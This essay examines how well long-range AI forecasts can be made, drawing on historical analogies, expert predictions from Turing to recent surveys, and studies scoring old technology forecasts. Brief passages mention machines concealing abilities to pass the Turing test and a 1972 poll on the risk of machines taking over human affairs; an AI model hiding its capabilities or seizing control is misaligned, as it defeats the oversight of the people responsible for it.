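Airliners stopped getting faster even though engineers had solved the main technical problem. Concorde never had a successor, and BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) attributes this largely to noise. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military aircraft make 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months to test whether the public would tolerate them. The test helped turn Americans against supersonic airliners. Congress stopped funding Boeing's design in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA effectively banned civilian supersonic flight over land.

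Physics causes the sonic boom but didn't stop the aircraft from flying. People disliked the noise, and the resulting legal ban closed routes that might have helped pay for a successor. In June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a noise limit. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that this could lead to three-hour flights from New York to London, only a little faster than Concorde.

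Crewed flight beyond Earth orbit stopped for even longer. In April 2026, the four astronauts of NASA's Artemis II mission became the first people to travel to the Moon since 1972 (Cutmore, *Artemis II in pictures*, 2026). They flew around it without landing, and NASA doesn't plan a landing before 2028. They travelled as far as 406,771 kilometres from Earth, beating the record Apollo 13 set in 1970 (Space Daily, *In April 2026, four Artemis II astronauts flew farther from Earth*, 2026) by less than 2 percent.

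Rockets had already taken people to the Moon, so the obstacle was the cost and a lack of political support for paying it. The gap lasted more than fifty years, so a 1972 forecast that nobody would visit the Moon in 2022 would have been correct, though it would have sounded absurdly pessimistic at the time.

The owners of the *Great Eastern* built it to carry passengers to the Far East, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* reports that "there was never the demand". The ship apparently never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. After its owners sold it, it laid a telegraph cable across the Atlantic, and the jump in the speed of sending messages was far larger than the ship's own jump in size. A forecaster could have been right that ships would get much bigger, and even that this one would be important, but wrong about what people would use it for.

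We think of these cases because they stopped, so they aren't a fair sample either. Unlike early guns, Concorde, the Apollo spacecraft and the *Great Eastern* were far ahead of their rivals in speed, distance or size. They are therefore evidence against assuming that rapid progress will continue, but not against the idea that a poor early technology can win. Ultrasound and the 1.8-inch drive are closer counterparts to the early gun.

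### How guns differ from AI

AI is much cheaper to copy than guns were, which should help it spread faster. An army needed another gun for every soldier, while a company that has trained a model can copy it at almost no cost and offer it to millions of people. But running the copies takes chips and electricity, and hospitals or courts may still take years to trust them.

Unlike a musket, AI can also help design better versions of itself. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests this may already matter. Sempere warns that rates taken from history might apply only while people do the research. If AI takes over most of it, a forecast based on the history of guns could badly underestimate how fast AI will improve.

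Firearms had one main function from 1350 to 2008, which was to hit and disable an enemy at a distance, so we can compare a handgonne with an assault rifle in a single table. AI has many functions. This gives it more ways to succeed, since it could fail at one kind of work and still transform another. But having many functions also makes "AI will overtake people" a much vaguer forecast than "guns will overtake bows". AI might be far better than people at mathematics in 2076 and still worse at some ordinary job.

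For the same reason, calling AI an early, inferior technology is only partly right in 2026. The description fits the daily research tasks on which Epoch AI found models below the standard it expects of employees, but not mathematics, where a model has already helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The pace at which firearms improved is an especially poor guide to AI. Guns took about 250 years to match the longbow's effective range, and longer still to match its rate of fire. A sceptic in 1350 who predicted that guns would still load far more slowly than bows in 1400 would have been right. Taken literally, the analogy therefore favours scepticism about what AI will be able to do by 2076. But AI has improved much faster than firearms did, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 shows.

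Competition could keep AI improving, but it could also raise the standard AI has to beat. Rulers had good reason to keep paying for better guns, because their enemies might get them first. AI companies and governments have similar rivalries, though money for AI could still run out, as it did for trips to the Moon. People can also use AI tools to improve their own work. On tasks where AI must beat people who use these tools, its competition is improving too, as ultrasound's was.

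### Brooks's analogy with flight

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks uses the history of flight to argue that human-level AI is a very long way off. He compares AI research from 1956 onwards to balloons, kites and gliders. He likens deep learning, the training of large neural networks behind today's leading systems, to the engine that made powered aircraft possible, and expects it to change the world as much as aircraft did. But in his analogy, reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon, which no improvement to an aeroplane would make possible. Researchers would have to invent the equivalent of rockets, which work on different principles.

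Brooks adds that nobody knows how hard reaching human-level AI will be. For planets of the same density, surface gravity rises in proportion to diameter. If Earth were twice as wide, he writes, today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. Two hundred years ago nobody could have shown whether such rockets would reach the Moon, and Brooks thinks we know as little about what human-level AI requires.

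Brooks and Erdil both expect new methods to replace today's. Erdil takes this as a reason to expect much more from AI than present systems suggest, and Brooks as a reason to expect a long wait. The analogy with flight can't settle who is right because it depends on the disputed assumption that human-level intelligence needs something as different from deep learning as a rocket is from an aeroplane. Brooks acknowledges that he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works".

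One could also easily use the dates in Brooks's analogy to support a forecast he didn't intend. The first powered aeroplane flew in 1903 and people landed on the Moon in 1969, 66 years later. Brooks puts deep learning's breakthrough about a decade before he wrote, or around 2010. Adding 66 years gives human-level AI in about 2076. Brooks would rightly reject that calculation, since he thinks nobody knows how long the gap will be.

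Other analogies are easy to find. The blogger Dynomight offers 13 for language models in *Historical analogies for large language models*. One is the Segway, the electric scooter that was supposed to transform transport, but twenty years later most people still walk. If language models follow the same path, they will work but usually won't be worth the trouble.

Each analogy places AI in a different reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how a new one will go. AI has something in common with weapons, aircraft, consumer gadgets and inventions that speed up research, and we can't tell from history alone which similarities matter most. A forecaster can at least choose the class before looking at how its members turned out, include the failures, and check whether another reasonable class would lead to a very different forecast.

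A single analogy can still show that something is possible. The history of guns disproves the rule that a technology can't replace one that does better on users' usual measures. Crewed spaceflight disproves the rule that a technology that has advanced quickly will keep advancing. It is a mistake to base a forecast about AI on either rule. To estimate how likely an outcome is, a forecaster also needs to know how often similar cases went each way. To predict a date, the forecaster needs a further reason to think that AI will advance at a pace similar to the earlier technology's. The two and a half centuries from handgonne to musket and the 66 years from the first aeroplane to the Moon don't provide that reason.

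## What have experts predicted for AI, and how did their fifty-year forecasts turn out?

Another way to forecast AI is to ask experts when they expect it to reach some level of ability. Researchers have made such predictions since 1950. A few were for about fifty years ahead, and those dates have now passed, so we can compare the predictions with what happened.

### Turing's forecast for 2000

The mathematician Alan Turing made the best known of these forecasts in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players. In the version now known as the Turing test, one is a person and the other is a machine pretending to be one, and the interrogator must tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage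 capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

Turing's forecast of computer storage was almost exactly right if we count only working memory, but far too low if we include hard disks. He expected computers to store about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, in fifty years. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, held about 165,000 bits, so he was predicting 6,000-fold growth, or a doubling every four years. Home computers sold in 2000 typically had 64 to 128 megabytes of working memory. But most of the Manchester machine's storage was on magnetic tracks, much like a hard disk, and a home computer's disk in 2000 usually held ten gigabytes or more, around a hundred times Turing's figure.

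The rest of the forecast took longer to test properly. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants and analysed 1,023 five-minute games. In each game, the interrogator talked to a person and a program at the same time. Jones and Bergen instructed some of the language models to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators picked the program as the human.

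| Program | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators are right at most 70 percent of the time, they mistake the machine for a person at least 30 percent of the time. With the persona, GPT-4.5 easily passed that 30 percent threshold, and interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real people. Without the persona, it passed the threshold with online participants and narrowly missed it with students.

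Turing's 30 percent mark was also fairly low. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, fooled the online participants in 20 of 73 games, or 27 percent, and two more wins would have taken it past the mark.

Programs had passed Turing's mark before 2025. In 2014 news reports credited a chatbot called Eugene Goostman with passing it, after it convinced 33 percent of judges that it was human in five-minute conversations at the Royal Society in London. Jones and Bergen (2023) report in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 percent of games with its best instructions in a public online test in 2023, while the slightly older GPT-3.5 passed in 20 percent. Their follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), put GPT-4 at 54 percent and real people at 67. Those interrogators talked to one player at a time, which is easier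 for the machine because they have no person to compare it with. Turing's fifty-year forecast took between 64 and 75 years to come true, depending on which test we count, which is a respectable error for a forecast made when the world had only a handful of computers.

Llama 3.1, which also beat the mark with its persona, needs far more storage than Turing expected. It has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or 6,500 times Turing's figure. A smaller program might also pass.

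Passing the test also meant less than Turing had hoped. He meant it to cover almost any field of human endeavour, and his sample questions involve a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. In practice, interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Some correctly identified the human because that player didn't know something that any AI should know, so to pass in 2025, a machine had to hide much of what it could do. Turing partly expected this. His imaginary machine takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by 100, as a person might.

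### RAND's panels of 1963 and 1964

In the early 1960s RAND tried to make long-range forecasting more systematic using the Delphi method. Dalkey's *Delphi* describes it as a set of procedures for drawing out and refining a group's opinions. Experts answer questionnaires separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. This is meant to let them learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most eminent or argues best.

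Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. They formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel went through four rounds, about two months apart:

1. The experts proposed developments that might happen within fifty years.
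2. They estimated how likely each development was to happen in each of several periods. From these answers Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave it an even chance. They then took the median year and the quartiles, the two dates that enclose the middle half of the answers.
3. Gordon and Helmer told the panel where it largely agreed, and asked dissenters for their reasons.
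4. The panel read the minority's reasons on the questions that were still open and gave dates again.

The automation panel, for example, was first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the later quartile was "never". Gordon and Helmer thought the question was too vague, so they replaced it with one about a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the third round, the median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the fourth round, they explained that "understands" meant only that the machine could answer printed English questions, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

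Programs that could answer a wide range of printed questions, including ones with diagrams, appeared only in the early 2020s. In the third round, a quarter of the panel had given dates of 2025 or later, which now look much better than the median. By the next round, most of those late dates had gone. The experts agreed more closely, but their typical answer had moved further from the truth. We can't attribute this to the feedback alone, because the clarified wording made the task sound easier and some panel members had changed between rounds.

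This kind of convergence was normal in the study. Across all the repeated questions, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five eighths of its original size. Gordon and Helmer also found a simple pattern in the final answers. If the median date was *x* years away, the quartiles were on average at about

2*x*/3 and 5*x*/3 years,

so the range was as wide as the forecast was long. The year by which experts felt 90 percent sure was typically about 1.8*x* away. The IQ machine was 26 years away, so if that question followed the pattern, the panel was 90 percent sure of having one by about 2011.

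Gordon and Helmer listed the automation panel's 25 developments in order of median date and gave exact dates for some, which narrows down the dates of the rest. The table covers the developments closest to AI.

| Development | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Computers look up legal information | 1974–79 | On time |
| Automated office work and services displace 25% of the workforce | 1974–79 | Not by then |
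| Translation with correct grammar | 1974–79 | Roughly 40 years late |
| Widespread automatic decisions in management and national planning | 1979 | Late, depending on what counts |
| Computers interpret medical symptoms | 1979–90 | Research programs on time, routine use much later |
| Widespread robot servants and refuse collectors | 1979–90 | Not yet |
| Machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Roughly 30 years late |
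| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Driverless taxis in some cities from about 2020 |
| Direct link between brain and computer extends intelligence | 2010 | Not yet |

The science panel was even more hopeful about translation, predicting automated translators between 1971 and 1975. In 1966 an American advisory committee concluded that machine translation of general scientific text didn't exist and wasn't expected soon. The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, according to histories quoted in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The experts may have been right that machine translation was possible, but their dates also depended on continued research funding.

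In RAND's 2020 review of its own study, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) lists automated translators among the many predictions that came true. That is fair if we judge only what computers would eventually do. But the timing also matters, because dates were the main product of the panels' questionnaires, and a government that had planned for translating machines in 1975 would have waited decades for them.

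The list also has gaps, since none of its 25 entries resembles a program that writes software or makes pictures. Gordon and Helmer had expected such gaps, and wrote that a study like theirs could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs and had to concentrate on what "can be extrapolated from the present". Experts may be extending trends in their heads, so asking them is less of an alternative to extrapolation than it seems.

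The study is a weaker test of fifty-year forecasting than its range suggests. Half of the automation panel's median dates fell within about twenty years, so most of the forecasts we can check are twenty-year ones. Many questions were also too vague to score, such as when automatic decisions would become "widespread". Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of the questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for the exact year of something that would happen gradually.

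The panel's worries about jobs sound much more modern than the dates it predicted. Almost all its members considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. The rest thought measures such as retraining and creating new kinds of work would prevent severe disruption.

### Simon, Good and the optimists

The early AI forecasts people usually quote are bolder than RAND's and cover shorter periods. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after Simon's forecast.

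The mathematician I. J. Good gave dates for something much larger. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that anyone built one within a century, which he thought likely. That gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. He expected such a machine to design a better one, and so set off an explosion of progress. Muehlhauser traces how Good's forecast changed:

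| Year of forecast | Good's date |
|---|---|
| 1959 | About 1979 |
| 1962 | 1978 |
| 1965 | More likely than not before 2001 |
| 1970 | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

Between 1959 and 1970, Good moved his central date fifteen years later. By his own estimate, his goal was four years further away in 1970 than it had been in 1959.

Some early researchers were hopeful because they believed that chess contained the core of human thought, so a program that played it brilliantly would be most of the way to general intelligence. Chess was in effect their benchmark, and it turned out to be a bad one, since Deep Blue could beat Kasparov but do almost nothing else. Some also assumed that working out how people think would take only a few years.

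Simon's most famous forecast, from 1960, was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep their comparative advantage in many jobs. But comparative advantage is the principle that each worker should do what they are relatively best at. A person can keep a job that a machine could do better, as long as the machine is worth more elsewhere. So Simon was still predicting that machines would be able to do any human job, even though he expected people to keep many of them.

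The cautious part of Simon's forecast has held up far better. He thought people would keep their greatest advantage in work that involves handling rough, unpredictable surroundings or dealing with others face to face. Much of that work is still hard to automate in 2026.

Other famous quotations from the period are less reliable. Marvin Minsky may never have made the forecast that Carlini quotes, of a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. The quotation comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine by Brad Darrach. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and researchers who had met Darrach accused him of inventing quotations. The article also gets Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That was also wrong, but by much less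 than the forecast in *Life*, which had a deadline of 1978 at the latest.

Some researchers avoided the problem by giving very wide ranges. In 1977 John McCarthy, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, said that human-level AI would need conceptual breakthroughs and would take between five and 500 years. Almost any outcome fits that range, so he can't have been badly wrong, but nobody could have used the forecast to decide anything, except perhaps not to count on a particular date.

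### What 67 computer scientists thought in 1972

Bold predictions are more quotable than cautious ones, so a collection of famous quotations is a poor sample of what researchers believed. A better sample comes from a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results, though it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. One question asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the answers as follows:

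| Time until human-level AI | Share of answers | Latest date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None |

The 59 percent in the first two rows were too optimistic, since no computer had adult human intelligence in 2022. The other 42 percent have not been proved wrong so far.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, argues that these results don't fit the usual story of absurdly optimistic early researchers. The median answer was fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years typical of much later surveys. The poll had more respondents than there are other pre-2005 predictions in the main historical collection, which consists mostly of public statements, and those tend to be more optimistic. Grace warns that respondents seem to have had only five options, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have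 chosen fifty.

But the poll doesn't show that researchers were as cautious in the 1950s and early 1960s, because by 1972 they had spent some fifteen years finding out how hard the work was. Muehlhauser dates the peak of excitement to between 1956 and 1973, and he thinks the failure of the early forecasts made researchers more careful for decades. When enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s, it was mostly for commercial programs that captured specialist knowledge in one narrow field. So AI researchers have not always promised human-level AI in twenty years. A small, prominent group did so for about a decade, and by 1972 most of the people Michie reported on expected to wait longer.

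We should be careful about praising the 42 percent who answered "more than fifty years." It was the safest answer because it covered any date from 2023 on. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Someone who thought AI was impossible could have given the same answer as someone who expected it in 2030, and they would have been right for very different reasons.

The poll also included an early question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

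### Asking the same question in two ways

Katja Grace, who wrote about Michie's poll, later led a series of much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports her team's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. As of early 2026, this was still the most recent large survey of its kind, according to Sarma and colleagues.

The survey's median forecast was 2047 for when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for when they could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

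Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Some respondents may have assumed this, but Grace and colleagues had told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. They also gave the two questions to different respondents, so nobody had to notice the conflict. Perhaps people think of chores when they read "every task", and of surgeons, judges and their own job when they read "every occupation". Whatever the reason, the answers can't both be good estimates of what AI researchers expect.

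This is a serious problem for a fifty-year forecast, because 2076 lies between the two dates. The typical researcher's answer to the first question implies that machines will more likely than not be able to do all human work by 2076, while the typical answer to the second implies that they probably won't.

Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which AI had a 50 percent chance of reaching a milestone, and others for the chance that it would do so within a fixed number of years. Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers to both questions. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. This suggests that many respondents don't have a date in mind until a survey asks for one, and then base it on whatever the question brings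 to mind.

### AI forecasts that have come due since 2021

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2047, and Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show whose judgment to trust. Those few cover short periods.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for experienced forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, to be about 13 percent in June 2022, but it was about 50. They expected 57 percent on a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the best model got 67.5. However, they overestimated progress in making image recognition resist deliberate tampering.

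The next year the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, held a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. The participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. They forecast when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, three years after the tournament.

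These forecasts erred in the opposite direction to those of the 1960s, which were too early. Simon predicted that chess would take ten years and it took forty, whereas the superforecasters predicted thirteen for the Olympiad and it took three. A forecaster who had learned from Simon and Good to distrust early dates would have done worse in 2022. We can't tell from these cases whether today's forecasts should be moved earlier or later, partly because nearly all the surprises since 2021 come from mathematics and tests with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest.

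The Olympiad result also counts against judging long-range forecasters by their general record. Both groups' predicted dates were far too late, but the AI experts came closer than the superforecasters, who had earned their title by being right about other things over shorter periods.

### How quickly the dates move

Experts' forecasts have changed so fast that they depend heavily on the year of the survey. Between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for general AI on the forecasting website Metaculus have shrunk from about fifty years to about five.

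Some movement is healthy, since people should change their minds when they learn something. But a good forecast already allows for what the forecaster expects to learn. If *P*₀ is today's probability of some event and *P*₁ is next year's, then

*P*₀ = the average of the possible values of *P*₁, weighted by how likely each is.

A forecaster who expects next year's probability to be higher should raise today's to match. Revisions should therefore be as hard to predict as the news. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters were reacting too slowly. Good's predicted date was fifteen years later in 1970 than in 1959, though it didn't move steadily, and researchers' predicted dates have recently moved earlier. Forecasters in both periods allowed too little for the possibility that their whole picture of the field was wrong.

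Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues find reassuring. This agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the methods were independent, because survey respondents, market traders and model builders all read about the same new AI systems. They could all overreact to the same news, or all be right about it.

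The AI Futures Project has revised its dates even more sharply. In its November 2026 update, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

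That is close to the machine Good expected in 1959, one that can help design its own successor. He thought it was about twenty years away, and the AI Futures Project thinks it is about one. The project's forecasters have far more evidence, because they can watch AI systems do research, which Good could only imagine. Their date is also near enough for everyone to check. If it passes without such a system, their next revision will show whether they treat the miss as a short delay or as a reason to doubt their method.

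## How accurate are long-range technology forecasts, and can anyone tell?

In 1733 Samuel Madden, an Irish clergyman, anonymously published *Memoirs of the Twentieth Century*, a book of letters supposedly written in the 1990s. The technology in it is almost the same as in Madden's own time. In his 1997, people still sail in ships with cannon and soldiers fight with swords and muskets, according to Semafor's *AI will be weirder than we can imagine* (2023). The biggest change is that the Catholic Church controls much of the world, which a Protestant clergyman of 1733 might well have feared.

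Madden's book may not have been meant as a forecast. Boston 1775's *Rev. Samuel Madden, the Lover of His Country* (2025) describes it as a criticism of Madden's own society in the vein of *Gulliver's Travels*, and a satire has no need to predict inventions such as the machine gun. Anecdotes of successful forecasts are just as easy to find. In 1900 the journalist John Elfreth Watkins interviewed scientists and predicted air conditioning, frozen meals and international telephone calls, according to Margolis's *And now for the forecast* (2000).

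Muehlhauser, who traced I. J. Good's changing dates for AI, also reviewed long-range forecasting in general for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Most arguments on the subject were anecdotal, with believers listing predictions that look prescient and skeptics listing failures. A few researchers have more usefully taken a whole set of old forecasts and checked as many as they could.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

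In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For a study published in 2002, Richard Albright had eight experts from industry and universities rate the forecasts on a five-point scale, which Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) describes. The experts gave a 1 to a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 to a good one that had come true, a 3 to something that might still happen, a 4 to a plain mistake, and a 5 to a prediction that baffled them. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent met that standard.

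The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields, according to a summary in Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). Albright suggested that computing and communication were easier to forecast because their costs were already falling steadily in 1967 and their capabilities were rising.

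Whether 45 percent is a poor result depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, which is ambiguous. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even odds, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range, odds of five to one, is a probability of 83 percent. If they thought everything on the first list was likelier than everything on the second, they should have expected more than 83 of the 100 innovations, and they got about 45.

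Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question are right 70 to 80 percent of the time. Kahn and Wiener did write that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but it is hard to read a list of "very likely" innovations as anything but a set of predictions.

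### Did it happen when they said it would?

A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues applied a stricter test to about 300 technology forecasts. They counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened near the predicted year, with a margin on either side of 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that year. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39 percent of the time, and longer ones only 14 percent. The longer ones covered at most 20 years, because the researchers removed anything beyond that as an outlier.

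Open Philanthropy then paid for a larger study of long-range forecasts, covering population, energy and the economy as well as technology (Mullins 2018, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*). Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000, but Mullins dropped one because it only cited other people's forecasts. The other 16 yielded 769 forecasts, of which 761 were specific enough to assess, but the researchers could establish what had happened for only 435. By the same 30 percent rule, 152 of those 435 succeeded, or 35 percent.

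The success rate did not fall for longer-range forecasts. It was 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond 20. These rates are less encouraging for a forecast about 2076 than they look, because the rule for counting a forecast as correct allows larger errors at longer ranges. It allows three years either way at ten years and nine at thirty. At fifty years it would allow fifteen, so a forecast made now for 2076 would count as correct if the event came at any time from 2061 to 2091.

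Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48 percent of the time and those from expert opinion 16 percent, but we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the method, because the two groups covered largely different subjects. Half of the trend forecasts came from a single United Nations report on urban and rural population, which changes slowly and which governments count carefully. Almost all the expert forecasts came from the RAND study of 1964 and were guesses about such things as robots.

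Mullins also compares each method with a random guess, which would succeed 21 percent of the time if the event were equally likely in any of 59 years. Mullins concludes that every method beats guessing, but expert opinion succeeded only 17 percent of the time in the sample used for this test. Mullins tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and a method that isn't significantly worse may still be no better. Trend forecasts, which succeeded 49 percent of the time in this sample, did clearly beat guessing. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, finds the random guess unconvincing as a standard and warns in his review for Open Philanthropy against drawing major conclusions from the study.

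### Military technology in 2020

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, two of the researchers who produced the infantry-weapon figures, found much higher accuracy. They collected 81 statements about what ground-warfare technology would be like in 2020 from works published in the 1990s, including a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

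The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and networks, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and Albright also found that forecasts about computers and communication were more accurate.

A technology counted as available if any developed country had built and tested a working system, if a company was selling one, or if a military was using one experimentally. It didn't have to be common, and it could have arrived years early. If a system forecast for 2020 appeared in 2005, the forecast counted as a success, though it would usually have failed under the 30 percent rule.

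The statements also varied greatly in difficulty. One was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield, and another was that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s. Others contradicted each other. Two forecasters expected combat aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while a third expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. The 76 percent is therefore an average over a mixed collection of statements and doesn't measure the accuracy of any single forecaster or method.

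| Study | Sample | Years ahead | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | Good prediction that had come true | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Longer forecasts among about 300 | 11 to 20 | Close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 checked forecasts | 10 or more | Close to the predicted year | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements | 20 to 30 | Working system exists somewhere | 76% |

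The standards differ so much that the range from 14 to 76 percent is weak evidence about whether forecasters have improved or whether military technology is unusually predictable.

### When 76 percent is a bad score

Suppose a forecaster predicts that 100 technologies will exist in 25 years, and 76 of them do. To judge this result, we need a baseline, which is what a simple method would have scored on the same list. One such method is to predict every technology that already has a working prototype and no others. The table applies this method to two invented lists.

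| List | Forecaster right | Simple rule right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 technologies with prototypes, of which 76 arrive, and 20 without, of which none arrives | 76 | 96 |
| 100 technologies without prototypes, of which 76 arrive | 76 | 24 |

The forecaster would have done better by following the rule on the first list, but on the second correctly predicted much that the rule would have gotten wrong. Both lists would appear in a study as "76 percent accurate". Kott and Perconti give no baseline, so we don't know which list theirs resembles more.

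There is a further problem, which they acknowledge and call perhaps far more profound than the others. They checked the technologies that forecasters named and did not count the ones that forecasters missed. Two different fractions matter:

share of forecasts that came true = hits / (hits + false alarms)

share of important technologies foreseen = hits / (hits + misses)

The four studies each estimate, in some form, the share of forecasts that came true. None estimates the share of important technologies that were forecast, which is hard to measure because someone would have to decide which technologies were important enough to include. A forecaster could be right every time and still never mention the most important invention. Kott sums up such research in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019) by writing that long-term predictions of military technology are right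 about 70 to 80 percent of the time. That is a fair summary of the scores, but it doesn't show how often forecasters missed an important weapon.

### Why the old forecasts are so hard to grade

In the Open Philanthropy review, Muehlhauser gives several reasons for learning so little from past forecasts, including the missing baseline and vague wording. By contrast, anyone can check the 1972 prediction that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level in 2000 was about 370, and it passed 380 about five years later, so the forecast was close but wrong on its date.

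In 1964, somebody predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. The forecast came true in 1997 with Deep Blue if chess is enough, but it was about twenty years too early if the machine has to answer a wide range of printed test questions.

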